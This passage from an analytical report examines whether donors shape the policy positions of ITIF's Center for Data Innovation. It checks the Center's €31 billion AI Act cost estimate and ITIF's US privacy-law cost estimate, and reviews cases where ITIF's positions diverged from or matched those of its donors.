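ITIF publishes "first principles" that would lead to many of the Center's positions even without donors' influence. It believes that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that regulation should impose the lowest possible costs. An organisation with those beliefs would probably oppose most of the AI Act. ITIF also wants rules to treat companies alike regardless of size, whereas the Digital Markets Act singles out the largest platforms.

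On privacy, the relevant principle is ITIF's view that policies putting individual interests above the wider public interest are "almost always harmful", including when the individuals are consumers. Someone who holds that view will tend to see a refusal to share data as a loss to everyone else.

These principles explain all three positions SOMO cites, which weakens any argument that relies only on the match between ITIF's views and its donors' interests. They do not rule out donor influence. ITIF has had corporate donors since at least 2007, a year after its founding, so there is almost no period without them to use for comparison. Donors may also exert influence by choosing which think tanks to fund, and this would work best with one that sincerely holds these principles.

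### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center estimated that the AI Act, then a draft, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, Mueller said in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report. The estimate left out any benefits and, as ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) explains, effects that the Center considered impossible to quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

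Mueller took his main numbers from a cost study that the European Commission had ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study put the cost of meeting the Act's requirements, for a company that met none of them already, at 17 percent of investment in an AI system. The requirements applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the researchers assumed that these made up 10 percent of AI investment.

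In its September 2021 rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act*, CEPS said Mueller had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI investment in Europe, high-risk or not. It said he had also ignored work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that their systems are accurate, and called the result a gross exaggeration. CEPS was defending its own work, but its numbers are easy to check.

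In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimate that the EU's costs would rise from €411 million in 2021 to €1.45 billion in 2025. The five-year total is €4.4 billion, a seventh of the Center's figure, even though it includes the cost of official conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the rules.

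The numbers also fit CEPS's account of how the error arose. A tenth of the Center's €10.9 billion for 2025 is €1.09 billion. The study put the compliance cost for that year, before conformity assessments, at €726 million, a third less. Work that companies would do anyway would explain such a difference.

In response, Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary and that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules. The table shows how the study's total would change if costs rose in proportion to the high-risk share and the study's other assumptions stayed the same.

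| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 5 percent (the Commission's low figure) | €2.2 billion |
| 10 percent (the study's assumption) | €4.4 billion |
| 15 percent (the Commission's high figure) | €6.6 billion |
| 35 percent (Mueller's figure) | €15.5 billion |

Even using Mueller's own share of 35 percent, the cost comes to only half of his €31 billion. That share is also higher than what the draft covered, because he counted whole sectors while the draft listed particular uses. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every use of AI in a school.

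Mueller had better grounds for doubting the 10 percent figure. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted the study's statement that "the actual proportion is unknown". According to Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, a later survey of more than 100 AI startups suggested that a third or more of AI systems might be high-risk. The startups had an interest in the answer, but they also knew their products. The true cost could well have been two or three times CEPS's estimate and still far below €31 billion.

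The Center's other headline finding, that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent, has the same problem. If 10 percent of investment is high-risk, abandoning all of it would cut the total by only 10 percent.

Mueller also rejected the deduction for work that companies would do anyway. He told Tech Monitor that if they were already doing it, the law was unnecessary. That argument addresses whether Europe needs the law, but it doesn't justify counting existing spending as part of the law's cost.

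His claim about small companies was better supported, though overstated. The Center warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS traced this figure to its own study, which found that a quality management system, a formal process for controlling how a product is made, would cost up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one. But Renda and colleagues had themselves warned that the cost might deter new companies from developing high-risk AI.

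Mueller said the Act would protect established firms from new competitors. If he was right, the Center's biggest donors stood to gain from the Act, so this part of his argument does not obviously serve large technology companies.

Two outside researchers, Haataja and Bryson, also found fault with the report. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, they noted that the Center had apparently confused the Commission's impact assessment with the study behind it, which treats some costs differently. They criticised the Commission's analysis as well.

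DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, later estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is less than a third of the Center's forecast for 2025. The comparison is rough because the Center's forecast was based on the draft Act, which differs from the final one.

The Center has issued no known correction. In December 2021 it published another report on the Act's costs. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate much ordinary software.

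The error in the €31 billion figure is a serious reason to doubt the Center's reliability, and it favoured the position that many of its donors held. It is much weaker evidence that donors caused the error. An analyst who already believed European regulation was ruinous could easily have accepted a high number without checking it properly.

### The cost of a US privacy law

ITIF had produced a similar estimate two years earlier, in a paper Castro co-wrote. *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) put the cost of a strict American law at about $122 billion a year, or $483 per adult, and the cost of a "targeted" law of the kind ITIF preferred at $6.5 billion.

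About $18 billion of the higher figure is the cost of complying, such as hiring data protection officers and answering people's requests for their data. The other $104 billion is lost economic value. ITIF got $71 billion of that by taking a McKinsey estimate that wider data sharing could be worth well over $1 trillion a year to the United States, and assuming that a strict privacy law would destroy 5 percent of it. Assuming 1 percent instead would cut that loss to about $14 billion and the total to $65 billion, while assuming 10 percent would raise the total to $193 billion.

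The comparison with ITIF's preferred law is also uneven, because the $6.5 billion includes compliance costs but not lost data sharing or less effective advertising. On compliance costs alone, the targeted law would be about 64 percent cheaper than the strict one, rather than 95 percent. ITIF also did not put a value on the privacy that either law would protect, although it argued that regulation is justified only when the benefits exceed the costs.

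ITIF was more candid about this estimate than the Center was about the AI Act, showing each step and calling its figures "back-of-the-envelope". Headlines can easily omit that caveat, and ITIF (2022) repeated the estimate three years later with almost the same total. Companies that depend on targeted advertising would have welcomed the result, but so would anyone who shared ITIF's view of data.

### When donors disagree

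ITIF's support for the anti-piracy bills of 2011 is the best evidence that it does not simply speak for internet companies. The Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act would have let courts order search engines and payment services, among others, to stop dealing with foreign piracy sites. The film industry wanted the bills, but Google and Facebook campaigned against them.

Taking that side does not seem to have hurt ITIF much. Google still listed ITIF among the groups it funded in 2017, and Alphabet was on the supporters list in 2026. An analyst at ITIF could reasonably conclude that one serious disagreement would not drive away a large donor, which makes self-censorship less likely.

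But the Motion Picture Association of America was also a donor, so ITIF was choosing between donors rather than defying all of them. ITIF's principles also include strong protection for intellectual property online, and it still counts an Indian court's use of its research on blocking piracy sites among its achievements. The case also dates from before the Center was publishing under its own name, and concerns neither AI nor privacy.

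A more recent example is California's AI safety law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before it passed, and the Center criticised it. By July 2026 Anthropic was on ITIF's supporters list.

Anthropic evidently gave to the Center despite the disagreement, so at least one AI company does not require a think tank to agree with it on everything. The disagreement is weaker evidence that the Center resists pressure, because Anthropic may not have been a donor when the Center took its position. Technology trade groups were also lobbying against the bill, so the Center could oppose Anthropic and still side with much of the industry.

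In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's use of publishers' content in its AI search features. The Center defended Google, a major donor, so its position fully matched the donor's interest. Google also sponsored a Center event the following month. The timing is a good reason for the Center to mention Google's support whenever it writes about the company, but it is not evidence of a deal, since ITIF had opposed special rules for large platforms for years.

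ITIF's principles explain the Center's position less fully in this case. ITIF believes in protecting intellectual property online, so it could have sympathised with the publishers, as it had with the film studios in 2011. The difference is defensible, since copying a whole film is not the same as summarising a web page, and the Center generally wants AI developers to be free to use public data. Still, two of ITIF's principles were in tension, and the Center chose the one that favoured its donor.
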